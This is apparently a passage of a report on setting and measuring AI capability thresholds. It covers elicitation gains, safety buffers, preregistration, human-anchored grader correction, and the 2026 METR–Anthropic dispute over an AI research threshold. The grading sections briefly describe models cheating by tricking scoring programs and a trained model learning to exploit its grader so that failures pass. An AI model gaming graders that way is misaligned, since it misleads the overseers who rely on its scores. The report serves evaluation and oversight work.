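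Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Under these rules, a pre-release version of Astra resolved two of the 68, or 3%, and the other four models resolved none. The researchers gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and some changes to the harness, and it resolved five conjectures across all its attempts.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
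|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra resolved conjectures 74 and 126 on every attempt, so the official score of two was not a fluke. The successes on the other three all cost more than $300, and three or four attempts are too few to say how often it would succeed again. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the benchmark run at roughly $20,000 and all the attempts together at over $220,000, so spending about eleven times as much raised the number of solutions from two to five. For 56 of the other 63 conjectures, Epoch gave Astra between two and five complete attempts each, and it solved none of them.

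Astra had resolved conjecture 1 during the official run. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the software that tracked spending used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. At Astra's real prices the solution had cost $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom removed it from the score. A 26% price cut would have brought it under the $300 budget and raised the score from two to three. A budget in dollars suits a threshold about what attackers can afford, but it also allows a model's score to rise because its developer lowered the price.

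Adamczewski and Bloom insist that five out of 68 is not a benchmark score, because the budgets varied and some conjectures got more attempts than others. That is a good reason not to compare it with other models' scores, but it should still count in assessing what Astra can do. With a cut-off of 5%, the official run (2.9%) puts Astra below the threshold and the full set of attempts (7.4%) puts it above.

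Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of those solutions came from a large release of proofs by OpenAI, so 17 is not an estimate of how many Astra would solve with better elicitation.

### Crossing a threshold after release

A model can cross a threshold months after its release (a retroactive crossing) if somebody finds a better way to use it, even though its weights haven't changed.

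OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol first scored 13.3% on the benchmark's public set of games. OpenAI read some of the attempts and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. After OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, the same model scored 38.3% with a sixth of the output. If a capability threshold had been set at 30%, the change in settings would have been enough to move the model past it.

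OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, so its customers had the stronger system all along and only the test result changed. The rise was therefore measurement drift. By contrast, a method invented after the release lets people do new things with the model. A developer needs to react in both cases, but with drift it has been wrong about the model since the release. Readers can tell the cases apart more easily if the developer reports scores under both the old and new methods.

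OpenAI looked for the fault because its model had solved hard mathematical problems and then failed at simple games, which was puzzling and a little embarrassing. A developer has much less reason to question a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, because that score lets it release the model with fewer safeguards.

Mathematics offers another possible case. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten new results by Astra. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge said that Claude Fable, which was already public, reproduced roughly half of them within 24 hours, working alone with a generic prompt and no internet access. Alpöge works for a competitor of OpenAI, and eWeek notes that his claim still needs a proper side-by-side comparison. If he is right, the public was already using a model that could produce such results before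 anyone thought to ask it for them.

Some ways of setting a cut-off make retroactive crossings more likely. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* suggests sorting tasks by difficulty and finding the level at which a model's success rate falls to a preset figure, such as 10%. A model that succeeds at 30% of level-3 tasks and 8% of level-4 tasks would be at level 3. A slightly better harness that raises its level-4 rate to 12% would move it up a whole level. A low preset rate is sensible for dangerous abilities, since one success in ten may be enough to do harm, but it needs a larger margin for error.

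A promise to delay a release until the safeguards are ready doesn't help once people are already using the model. The developer can still restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights are public.

### The safety buffer

To guard against retroactive crossings, a developer can leave room for improvement when it first assesses the model. The rule is

measured score + expected elicitation gain before the next assessment < cut-off

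The developer can estimate the gain by retesting a stored model with newer methods. Suppose a stored model scored 68% on the invented test six months ago and scores 74% today. Better elicitation has added 6 points in six months. If the next assessment is six months away and methods improve at the same pace, the model should reach 74 + 6 = 80%, which is below the cut-off of 85%. The model that scored 83% fails the rule because 83 + 6 = 89%. It would need stronger safeguards now, even though its measured score is below the cut-off.

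The rule sets the early-warning threshold at 79%, since any model that scores 79% or more could be expected to reach 85% before the next test. If the developer tests only once a year, the expected gain doubles to 12 points and the early-warning threshold drops to 73%, so the model at 74% would fail too.

The real gain may be larger than the expected gain. If the developer's forecast errors have a standard deviation of about 4 points, the model at 74% has roughly a one in ten chance of gaining the 11 points it needs to reach the cut-off within six months. To reduce that chance to one in twenty, the developer has to allow for a gain of about 12.6 points, which lowers the highest acceptable score to 72.4%.

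Buffers work best against gradual improvement. The two settings that OpenAI switched on raised Sol's score by 25 points, more than any forecast from a 6-point trend would have covered. The developer has to find such faults before it measures anything, which is why METR says to repair spurious failures first. METR also recommends checking the forecast afterwards, by comparing it with the performance people later achieved and by having another team try to beat the original score.

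Percentage-point gains on different tests can't be compared directly, so some researchers prefer a common unit. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel use the "compute-equivalent gain", which is how many times more computing power the developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. They warn that their write-up contains a lot of guesswork.

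### What developers have promised

Anthropic's early policy expressed its buffer in similar units. It called for a "scaling buffer" that left room for roughly a sixfold increase in effective training compute. In October 2024, Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy and admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer. It said that its techniques could not give confident predictions of that kind, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates.

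In the same review, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. It cited best-of-N, in which a model makes several attempts and the evaluator keeps the best, and chain-of-thought prompting, which tells a model to reason in writing before it answers. Anthropic believed the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low, and it began to record such gaps systematically. Missing techniques matter less when a model is far below a threshold. But if elicitation can improve a model's performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, then applying the basic techniques to a model tested without them could use up a sixfold buffer.

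Anthropic also extended the interval between its evaluations from three months to six, because it wanted to avoid rushed elicitation. This will probably improve the measurements, but the buffer has to cover twice as much time.

Current policies cover elicitation effort more than margins. OpenAI commits to strong elicitation and to treating the result as a lower bound, which implies a margin but doesn't set its size. Anthropic's current policy lets its staff choose the evidence, so outsiders have to read the risk report to learn how hard the staff tried and how much margin they left.

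*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that grades developers' policies, quotes one framework that allows but does not require the developer to test more often, or move its alert threshold, "if the rate of progress suggests our safety buffer is no longer adequate". The reviewers gave the framework 25% for its treatment of later improvements, and asked which enhancements the developer had used and how it had forecast future ones. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers leave buffer room or give each assessment an expiry date. An expiry date is easier for outsiders to check because they can see whether it has passed.

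### Whether any real attacker could do this

Evaluators who use every available elicitation method may measure capabilities that no attacker could elicit. The developer has the weights, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and engineers who know it well, while a small terrorist group has none of these. If the threshold concerns such a group, maximal elicitation will cause the model to reach it too early, and the developer will pay for safeguards or withhold a useful model because of an ability that only its own staff can draw out.

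The usual reply is to match elicitation to the threat. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to work out what the relevant attackers could realistically achieve with their resources, and AISI separates attackers by technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. A state agency that has stolen a model's weights can fine-tune them, while a novice working alone may only be able to prompt the model through a subscription.

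This is sound in principle, but it is easy to underestimate what attackers can afford. In AISI's study with Irregular, an attempt with the full 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which almost anyone could afford. Astra's better harness on ARC-AGI-3 was also the cheaper one. Most individuals could not afford the $220,000 that Epoch spent on the Erdős conjectures, but a company or a state could, and more people could if prices fell. A popular model also has far more users than evaluators, and once one user finds a method that works, others can copy it.

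The objection is weakest for refusals. Refusals are a safeguard, and the test is meant to find out how strong the safeguards need to be. A developer might argue that its low-refusal version overstates the danger because outsiders only get the version that refuses, but it would then be counting refusals as a lack of ability and assuming that they work.

For AI research thresholds, the people who would use the model to speed up research are the developer's own staff, so there is no attacker whose abilities the tests might overestimate. The staff already have the weights, the best harness and the largest computing budget. If the developer's tests use less elicitation than its researchers use in their daily work, the score will be too low.

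## Fixing the measurement in advance

A developer can prevent many unnoticed changes to a threshold by deciding how it will measure the capability before it sees any results. Researchers in medicine and psychology call this preregistration. They file a dated plan for an experiment and its analysis, which readers can later compare with the study itself. For a capability threshold, the plan has to cover every choice that could change the verdict.

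### What to write down

| Choice | What the invented developer writes |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000 tasks drawn at random from a larger pool. Nobody removes a task because models find it easy. |
| Grader | The model version, its full instructions, the rubric, and what happens if it refuses to grade. |
| Elicitation | The harness, token budget and number of attempts. Staff tune these only on separate practice tasks. |
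| Cut-off | 85%, because the company's engineers complete about 85% of the tasks in the time allowed. |
| Cheating | An attempt that tricks the scoring program counts as a failure. The report gives the number of such attempts. |
| Missing data | Staff rerun a crashed attempt once. If it crashes again, it counts as a success. |
| Standard of proof | The model counts as having reached the threshold unless the whole 95% interval is below 85%. |
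| Changes | Before the test, staff file a dated amendment. After it, they report results under both the old and new rules, and the more cautious verdict stands until the next assessment. |

How a developer handles missing data can change the verdict. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 attempts crash twice and the model passes 820 of the other 970. Its score is 84.5% if the developer drops the crashed attempts, 82.0% if it counts them as failures and 85.0% if it counts them as successes. Counting them as successes is harsh, but it fits a standard that requires the developer to show that the model is below the threshold. It also gives staff a good reason to fix the crashes.

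*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template for specifying the grader in advance. Researchers commit to the grader's prompt and model version, and to a procedure for handling refusals and disagreements between graders. They also disclose their pilot tests, including how many prompts they tried. Trying fifteen prompts before choosing one isn't necessarily wrong, but readers should know about it because the chosen prompt may have looked best by luck.

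A plan can also commit evaluators to a bad choice. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) objected that the first version of Anthropic's policy set quantitative thresholds without rigorous justification. Setting a threshold in advance doesn't justify it, so the plan should give the evidence behind the figure, such as how many engineers attempted the tasks and how much their results varied.

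Outsiders need proof that the plan came before the results. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), a study of AI scoring of scientific manuscripts, put its plan in a public code repository and relied on the time the public server received it, because researchers can forge the dates on their own edits. A developer can't publish secret test tasks, but it can publish a cryptographic hash of them, a short string computed from the file. If the developer later shows the tasks to a checker, the checker can detect any alteration because the altered file would produce a different string.

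The plan is most convincing if it is fixed before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) first tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models, then registered its datasets, configurations, exclusion rules and cut-offs on 25 March 2026. It later ran the same protocol on six models released after that date, and treated only the first of these as the confirmatory test. A developer could do the same with each new generation of models, since it usually knows that another is coming.

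The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reasonably objects that preregistration "may sometimes be undesirable", because evaluators often discover the flaws in an experiment only while running it. But a plan can allow changes as long as it records them. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), which audits how evaluation rules affect model rankings, logged 147 amendments to its plan, kept every negative result and halted four defective runs. That many amendments would make a threshold verdict hard to follow, but readers could at least find the ones made after the results came in.

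A plan should permit repairs like the two settings that raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. Under the hypothetical developer's rule, the report would include both scores, and the higher one would determine the verdict. By design, a late change can bring in stronger safeguards at once, but a change that would remove them has to wait for the next assessment.

### Building an anchor set

An anchor set is a fixed collection of attempts with trusted human grades, which the developer uses to check every new grader. The invented developer could build one as follows:

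1. Store several hundred attempts by several models, with all their code and logs. Include cheating, plausible failures and correct work in an unexpected form.
2. Remove the automated grades and anything that identifies the model.
3. Ask two experts to grade each attempt separately, and a third to settle disagreements.
4. Keep the grades away from the people who build graders, and keep the whole set out of training data.
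5. Run each new grader on the set and calculate *s*, the share of successes it passes, and *f*, the share of failures it passes.

The second step, called blinding, matters because an expert who knows that a report came from the company's newest model may expect it to be good, and one who sees that the automated grader passed it may look less carefully for mistakes. The third step matters because experts often disagree about long tasks. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, similarly committed in advance to checking its automated coding against two people's judgments.

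The set needs many failures to estimate *f* precisely. A random sample of 200 attempts by a model that succeeds 80% of the time contains about 40 failures. If the grader passes 16 of them, the estimate of *f* is 40%, but the 95% interval runs from about 25% to 55%. With 200 failures and the same rate, the interval narrows to about 33% to 47%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) includes an algorithm for deciding how many responses of each type people should grade.

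A developer could save effort by checking its grader with another AI model, but it would then have to check that model too. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* ends this chain of checks with preregistered materials and anchors. The anchors still become outdated, because last year's models may not have made the mistakes that this year's model makes. The developer therefore adds a batch of attempts by each new model and keeps the old ones for comparison.

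### Changing the grader or the test

When the developer replaces its grader, it can run the new one on stored attempts. Suppose the January model scored 78% with the old grader, and the new grader gives the same 1,000 attempts 86.4%. In September, a second model scores 89% with the new grader. The improvement is 2.6 points when the same grader is used for both models, although the published scores differ by 11 points. Regrading takes little compute because the January model doesn't have to attempt anything again. The comparison can still mislead if the new grader is more lenient towards one of the two models.

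If the tasks or harness change, stored attempts aren't enough, and the developer has to run the old and new methods side by side on the same models. Exam boards have a similar problem when they replace one version of an exam with another, since one may be harder. In a process called equating, they give both versions to comparable groups of students, or put some of the same questions in each, and work out which scores on the two versions correspond.

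Suppose five stored models score 48%, 58%, 68%, 78% and 88% on the developer's old test, and 8%, 16%, 24%, 32% and 40% on a harder one. A simple method, linear equating, assumes that scores the same number of standard deviations from the mean correspond:

new cut-off = new mean + (new standard deviation / old standard deviation) × (old cut-off − old mean)

The mean score is 68% on the old test and 24% on the new one, and the new scores are 0.8 times as spread out. The old cut-off of 85% therefore becomes 24 + 0.8 × (85 − 68) = 37.6% on the new test. The model that scored 88% on the old test and 40% on the new one is above the cut-off on both, so changing the test no longer reverses the model's result.

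Real scores wouldn't fall on such a neat line, and five models give only a rough conversion. The method also assumes that both tests measure the same ability. If the old test measures how well a model speeds up code and the new one measures how well it comes up with original research ideas, no formula can make their scores interchangeable. The developer should run both tests side by side before every current model scores nearly 100% on the old one, because after that it has to find weaker stored models to link the two.

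### Keeping the grader independent

A second AI grader from another developer can catch some errors. Both graders mark every attempt, and experts review those on which the graders disagree. Suppose the tested model fails 200 tasks and the first grader wrongly passes 80 of them. If the second grader also passes 40 of those 80, the experts will correct the 40 disputed grades but miss the 40 that both graders got wrong. Experts should also check a random sample of the attempts on which the graders agree. The plan must specify in advance which grade counts, or the developer could choose between two scores.

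Sending an unreleased model's work to a competitor for grading raises secrecy problems. A developer can avoid them by running another company's open-weight model on its own computers. It can then store that exact grader for later use, whereas a competitor could change or withdraw a model it hosts. However, the available open-weight models may be weaker than the developer's own, and models from different companies still share many mistakes.

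The developer should never use the threshold grader as a training reward, because training would teach the model to produce failures that the grader marks as passes. The ban has to cover close copies, such as the same grader with a slightly different rubric. It also has to cover using the grader to choose between versions of a model. If chance gives each score a standard deviation of about one point, the highest-scoring of 20 equally capable versions will score almost two points above its true level on average.

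In practice, one team owns the grader, and the company logs every use of it. Most of the developers the Frontier Model Forum describes already separate their assessment teams from their model-building teams, but this won't protect the grader if the training team can copy its code. The ban keeps developers from training models with a good grader of research, which would be very useful. A developer that breaks the ban by accident may find out by comparing the grader's grades with experts' grades on the newly trained model's work. If *f* has jumped from 10% to 40%, one likely explanation is that the grader leaked into training.

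### Holding tasks back

Held-out tasks are tasks that nobody uses to train the model or tune the test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends dividing tasks into three sets. Evaluators would use two to five tasks for a first look at the model's behaviour, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. The paper says they shouldn't look at the final set until they have finished tuning. The network, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, calls failure to separate the tuning and final sets one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

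The hypothetical developer has 1,000 tasks in its final set, so it would need a pool of roughly 3,300 to 5,000 tasks to follow those percentages. That would be very expensive for tasks lasting several days. But the network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, and a few hundred practice tasks may be enough to tune a harness.

The developer can also keep a reserve of unused tasks to detect leaks. If a model scores 86% on tasks that have been in use for two years and 79% on 200 equally difficult tasks from the reserve, it may have seen some of the old tasks or their solutions during training. An outside body could hold the reserve. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US government programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, starting with large models that process both images and text.

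### Correcting the score with human grades

Even a grader that makes many mistakes can be useful if experts measure its average error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for combining a small number of trusted measurements with many machine predictions. It requires no assumptions about how the machine makes its predictions. For an average test score, the formula is

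corrected score = mean automated grade + mean of (human grade − automated grade)

The score is the sum of two terms. The first comes from the automated grader's marks on a large set of attempts. The second corrects for the grader's bias, using a random sample of attempts by the same model that both experts and the grader mark. It lowers the score if the grader is too lenient and raises it if the grader is too harsh.

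In the invented test, the lenient grader gives 1,000 attempts a mean score of 86.4%, which is above the cut-off. The developer then draws 200 further tasks from the same pool, and both experts and the grader mark the model's attempts at them. The human grades are lower by 6.4 points on average, so

corrected score = 86.4% − 6.4% = 80.0%

(These are the figures for an average sample. In a real sample of 200, the difference would have to correspond to a whole number of attempts, such as 13, or 6.5 points.)

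The uncertainty has two parts, as Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show:

standard error² = variance of automated grades / 1,000 + variance of differences / 200

The variance of the automated grades is 0.864 × 0.136 = 0.1175. Each difference is 0 if the expert and the grader agree, −1 if the grader passes a failed attempt and +1 if it fails a successful one. This grader passes 40% of failed attempts and fails 2% of successful ones, so it disagrees with the experts on 0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 9.6% of attempts. The variance of the differences is 0.096 − 0.064² = 0.0919. The standard error is √(0.1175 / 1,000 + 0.0919 / 200), or about 2.4 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 75.3% to 84.7%.

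The whole interval is below the 85% cut-off, but only just, so the developer can rule out a crossing at this confidence level. With only the 200 human grades, the estimate would still be 80.0%, but the interval would run from about 74.5% to 85.5%, so the developer couldn't rule out a crossing. But if the experts had passed just two of the attempts that they failed and the grader passed, the estimate would be 81.0% and the interval would include the cut-off.

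Without the 1,000 automated grades, the developer would need about 277 human grades instead of 200 to get equally narrow intervals, so the automated grades save only about 77 human grades. At an hour each, 200 human grades are feasible. If each took 20 hours, as they might for replications of research papers, the 200 grades would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of one person's working time.

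The developer can narrow the interval by giving the automated grades less weight. *PPI++* (2023) uses the data to choose a weight between 0, which uses only the human grades, and 1, which gives the formula above. In this example the best weight is about 0.66, and the interval shrinks to roughly 75.6% to 84.4%. The plan should also specify how the weight will be chosen.

### When the correction can be trusted

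The first assumption is that experts grade a random sample of attempts. If they grade only short attempts because those take less time, they may miss the long reports on which the AI grader is most lenient. Staff also must not use the same 200 human grades both to improve the AI grader and to correct it, because the grader would look more accurate on those attempts than on the other 1,000.

The tasks must also be independent. Suppose they come in groups of five from the same software project, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.25. The variance then doubles (1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2), and the interval widens to about 73.3% to 86.7%, which includes the cut-off. The developer can account for this correlation by analysing whole projects instead of single tasks, but will need more projects to reach the same precision.

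The developer also has to say what the score is meant to describe. The US standards institute, NIST, distinguishes between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on the wider range of tasks they represent. If experts had graded 200 of the original 1,000 attempts, and the developer made a claim only about those 1,000, the interval would be narrower, about 76.2% to 83.8%. But a threshold for research ability concerns the wider range of tasks, so the developer should use the wider interval.

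Finally, the human grades must be correct. The formula moves the score towards what the experts would have given, whether or not they were right. If the true score is 80.0%, and the experts wrongly pass 10% of failures and wrongly fail 1% of successes, the corrected score will be about 81.2%. Collecting more grades of the same quality would narrow the interval but would not remove this error.

A developer might be tempted to skip the new human grades and reuse those from an earlier model. It can do this with an older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which reverses the pass-rate formula:

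corrected score = (automated score − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* finds that this type of correction still works when the tested work changes, if the grader's errors depend only on whether the work is correct. That condition is doubtful for a dependent grader. Suppose training has taught a new model to exploit the grader, so *f* rises from 40% to 60% while the true success rate stays at 80%. The automated score is then 90.4%. Using the old rates of 98% and 40% gives (90.4 − 40) / (98 − 40) = 86.9%, which wrongly puts the model above the cut-off. Subtracting the old difference of 6.4 points gives 84.0%. New human grades would show a difference of 10.4 points and bring the estimate back to 80.0%.

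*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this problem with real models. On a set of biology exam questions, *s* − *f* for the grader Mistral Large was 0.09 when it marked Google's Gemma 3 and 0.38 when it marked Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. In the worst case in the study, reusing one model's calibration led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better. Fiedler recommends measuring *s* − *f* separately for each model and reporting its size and how much it differs between models. A developer therefore needs some new human grades even to find out whether it can reuse the old ones.

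### What a fixed method can miss

A grader that the developer never changes may fail work that is better than anything its rubric describes. Suppose a new model succeeds at 90% of the tasks, but the old grader passes only 82% of the model's successes, along with 5% of its failures. The automated score is then 74.3%, well below the cut-off. Experts grade 200 further attempts and score them 15.7 points higher on average than the grader does. Adding this difference to the automated score gives a corrected score of 90.0%.

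In this case the grader is so poor that the plain correction is less precise than human grades alone. Its interval runs from about 84.1% to 95.9%, while the 200 human grades give 85.8% to 94.2%. Reducing the weight of the automated grades to about 0.30 gives 86.4% to 93.6%. Only the two narrower intervals show that the model has crossed the threshold. The developer should keep the old grader long enough to compare results, replace it when it starts missing good work, and report both scores at the changeover.

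The objection that experts may no longer be able to judge the work is harder to answer. If they can't judge 20 of the 200 attempts, the corrected score is 10 points higher when those attempts count as successes than when they count as failures. Giving experts more time and AI tools may help, but the tools bring back some of the dependence on AI graders. The developer can also choose problems whose answers it already knows, or wait to see whether a proposed training method works at a larger scale. These checks cover only some research, and the second can take months. For the rest, the developer can honestly report only a range of scores, and the standard of proof then determines how it treats the model.

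Some measures need no grader. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how researchers spend their time, how many researchers a company employs, how it allocates its computing power, and what share of its research spending goes to capital rather than labour. If AI systems were replacing researchers, one would expect the share spent on computing to rise and the number of researchers per project to fall. But a rise in chip prices would also increase the computing share, and a hiring freeze would also reduce the number of researchers, so Chan and colleagues recommend using several measures together.

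They also propose randomised trials comparing people and AI systems. In one design, the company would randomly assign research tasks to people with and without AI help and compare how long they take. Measuring time avoids a grader's bias towards a familiar writing style, although somebody still has to decide when a task is finished. Such trials take far more effort than counting staff. Measures of a whole company show a change only after it has happened, so they are better as a check on the test score than as an early warning.

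Fixed tasks also leak and saturate. The developer can replace, say, a fifth of them each year and use the remaining 800 to convert scores between the old and new versions. This limits the damage from leaks, but after five years none of the original tasks may be left, and small errors in each conversion can add up. Testing a few stored models on the newest version every year would show whether the scale has drifted.

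### What existing standards require

The best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the closest thing to an official checklist. It recommends that evaluators use the same graders and rubrics when they compare models, check AI graders against human judgments on a representative sample, label every version of an evaluation, and keep the grader's logs as well as the tested model's. It also suggests prediction-powered inference as one way to make AI grades more reliable, and calls preregistration best practice.

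However, the document is guidance for outside evaluators, and it leaves out two topics that matter for threshold verdicts. It doesn't cover how to interpret results, including what cut-off and standard of proof to use. Tests of AI agents are also outside its main scope, although the network says many of its practices apply to them.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a similar voluntary draft in January 2026 that does cover agents. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) goes further on timing. It proposes a reporting format that would record whether designers publicly registered their plan, including their criteria for selecting and excluding tasks, before they built the evaluation.

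The European Union's code of practice has more force because, although signing it is voluntary, regulators will assume that companies following it comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The International Network says the code requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) adds that elicitation must be at least state of the art and match the abilities of likely attackers. A developer could use an anchor set and a corrected score to help demonstrate these qualities, but could also try other methods.

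Company practice is looser. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers may sometimes preregister their methods, and that many may specify in advance how large an improvement triggers a fuller assessment. OpenAI's cut-offs are only indicative and Anthropic chooses its evidence case by case, so neither company gives outsiders a binding plan to compare with the verdict.

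## The 2026 dispute over Anthropic's AI research threshold

Anthropic published Risk Reports in February and August 2026, and in both it found that its models had not reached the research threshold. METR reviewed the February report's argument in May, then spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data. In November, a METR staff member said that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold, while Anthropic was still preparing its own answer.

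### A survey of 16 people

In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low". Anthropic argued that the danger becomes plausible once AI can automate nearly everything people do to advance research in an important field. Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, was far from that level of automation. Anthropic used AI research as a stand-in for other fields because it knows that field best.

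Most of the task tests could no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. The model had saturated, or nearly saturated, most of one internal suite. On another, which uses scaled-down versions of past research projects, it scored 0.613. Anthropic had decided, based on the judgment of the suite's designer, that a score below 0.6 would rule out this equivalence. Opus 4.6 was therefore just above the mark, which served as an early-warning threshold for full automation. The model solved only about 21 of the 45 hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, but failure to fix bugs is weak evidence about research ability.

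Anthropic therefore relied heavily on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether, with better tools and a better harness, the model was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. None of them thought so. They said it couldn't manage itself through a week of ambiguous work and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. Their estimates of how much it increased their own productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or a doubling.

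METR concluded that this evidence did not adequately support the verdict. One problem was the sample size. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 people at random, zero out of 16 would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 17% of all staff thinking the opposite. METR wanted more detailed answer options too. If all 16 people had put the chance of a replacement at 45%, Anthropic would have reported the same result as if they had all put it at 1%. METR also criticised the survey's framing. Its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

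Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. Leaving that person out barely changes the result, since zero yeses out of 15 is compatible with up to 18% of staff answering yes. But under a ruling-out standard, a missing answer should count as a yes, and one yes out of 16 is compatible with up to 26%.

METR's most important objection was that AI could greatly accelerate research long before it fully automated it. The survey question closely matched AI R&D-4, the lower threshold that Anthropic dropped the same month. The question was relevant to full automation, because a model that can't replace a junior researcher can't replace the whole staff. But a model can speed up researchers without replacing any of them, and in half of their estimates, staff said their own productivity had at least doubled.

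METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Anthropic planned to revise the public report, but METR updated its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to cover the expected changes and still found the support for the conclusion inadequate.

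### A bend in the curve

In the February report, Anthropic also judged, with low confidence, that its models had been improving at a "relatively steady" pace for about a year. Two months later, it added Claude Mythos Preview to its capabilities index and found that the trend bent upward.

That index, AECI, is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number for each model. Epoch's method gives every model a capability *C* and every benchmark a difficulty *D*, and predicts

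expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A program finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Suppose *a* is 1. A model whose capability is one unit above a benchmark's difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it should score 88%. On a much easier benchmark, the same improvement might take a model from four units above to five, which only raises the score from 98.2% to 99.3%. Easy benchmarks therefore do little to separate strong models.

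Few benchmarks were hard enough for Mythos Preview. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, also notes that different reasonable selections of benchmarks could favour or penalise the model, and that few tests or models linked the company's internal data to public data. Anthropic accepted that the bend was real but attributed it to advances by human researchers. The summary adds that a model's score on the index reflects the work that went into building it, not what the model will contribute to its successors.

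In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought it was too early to tell. Mythos was a single data point, and the jump could have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic might not be able to sustain.

Productivity measures suggested a larger effect but were harder to interpret. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reported that the model made staff about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discussed what this meant. On a straightforward reading, Anthropic would value having the model as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour. According to the article's title, this would mean much shorter AI timelines if true.

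In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much coding agents had increased researchers' output, using data on code instead of opinions. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa concluded that the agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though others at METR disagreed.

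Under a common economic formula, eight times the code could mean only twice the research output. The formula makes output proportional to code^*k* × other work^(1 − *k*), where *k* is the weight given to coding. If *k* is one third and the other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^(1/3) = 2. Kwa assumes that the extra code is no wordier or worse than the old code. If eight times as many lines do only four times as much, the factor falls to about 1.6. Even when researchers' output doubles, overall progress can increase by much less.

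### What the August report measured

AI crosses Anthropic's threshold if it either doubles the pace of progress or fully substitutes for the company's research staff. The doubling would probably come first, since AI can double the pace while people still do part of the work. It could therefore serve as an early warning of full substitution.

CoBench, the test in which models diagnose problems Anthropic has already solved, concerns the first condition. According to thezvi, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally, scored 62.8%. Anthropic set the mark for full substitution at 85%.

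Anthropic already knows the cause of each problem in CoBench, so graders can check each diagnosis against a known answer. A dependent grader would therefore do less damage than in open-ended research. For Model 2's true score to be 85%, a grader that never passed a wrong diagnosis would have to reject 26% of the correct ones. That is possible but very harsh, so grading errors alone probably don't explain why Model 2 fell short.

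The 85% mark is easier to dispute. A developer could test such a mark by giving the problems to researchers who hadn't worked on them. If they scored 65%, Model 2 would be close to their level on this kind of task, even though it was 22 points short of the official mark.

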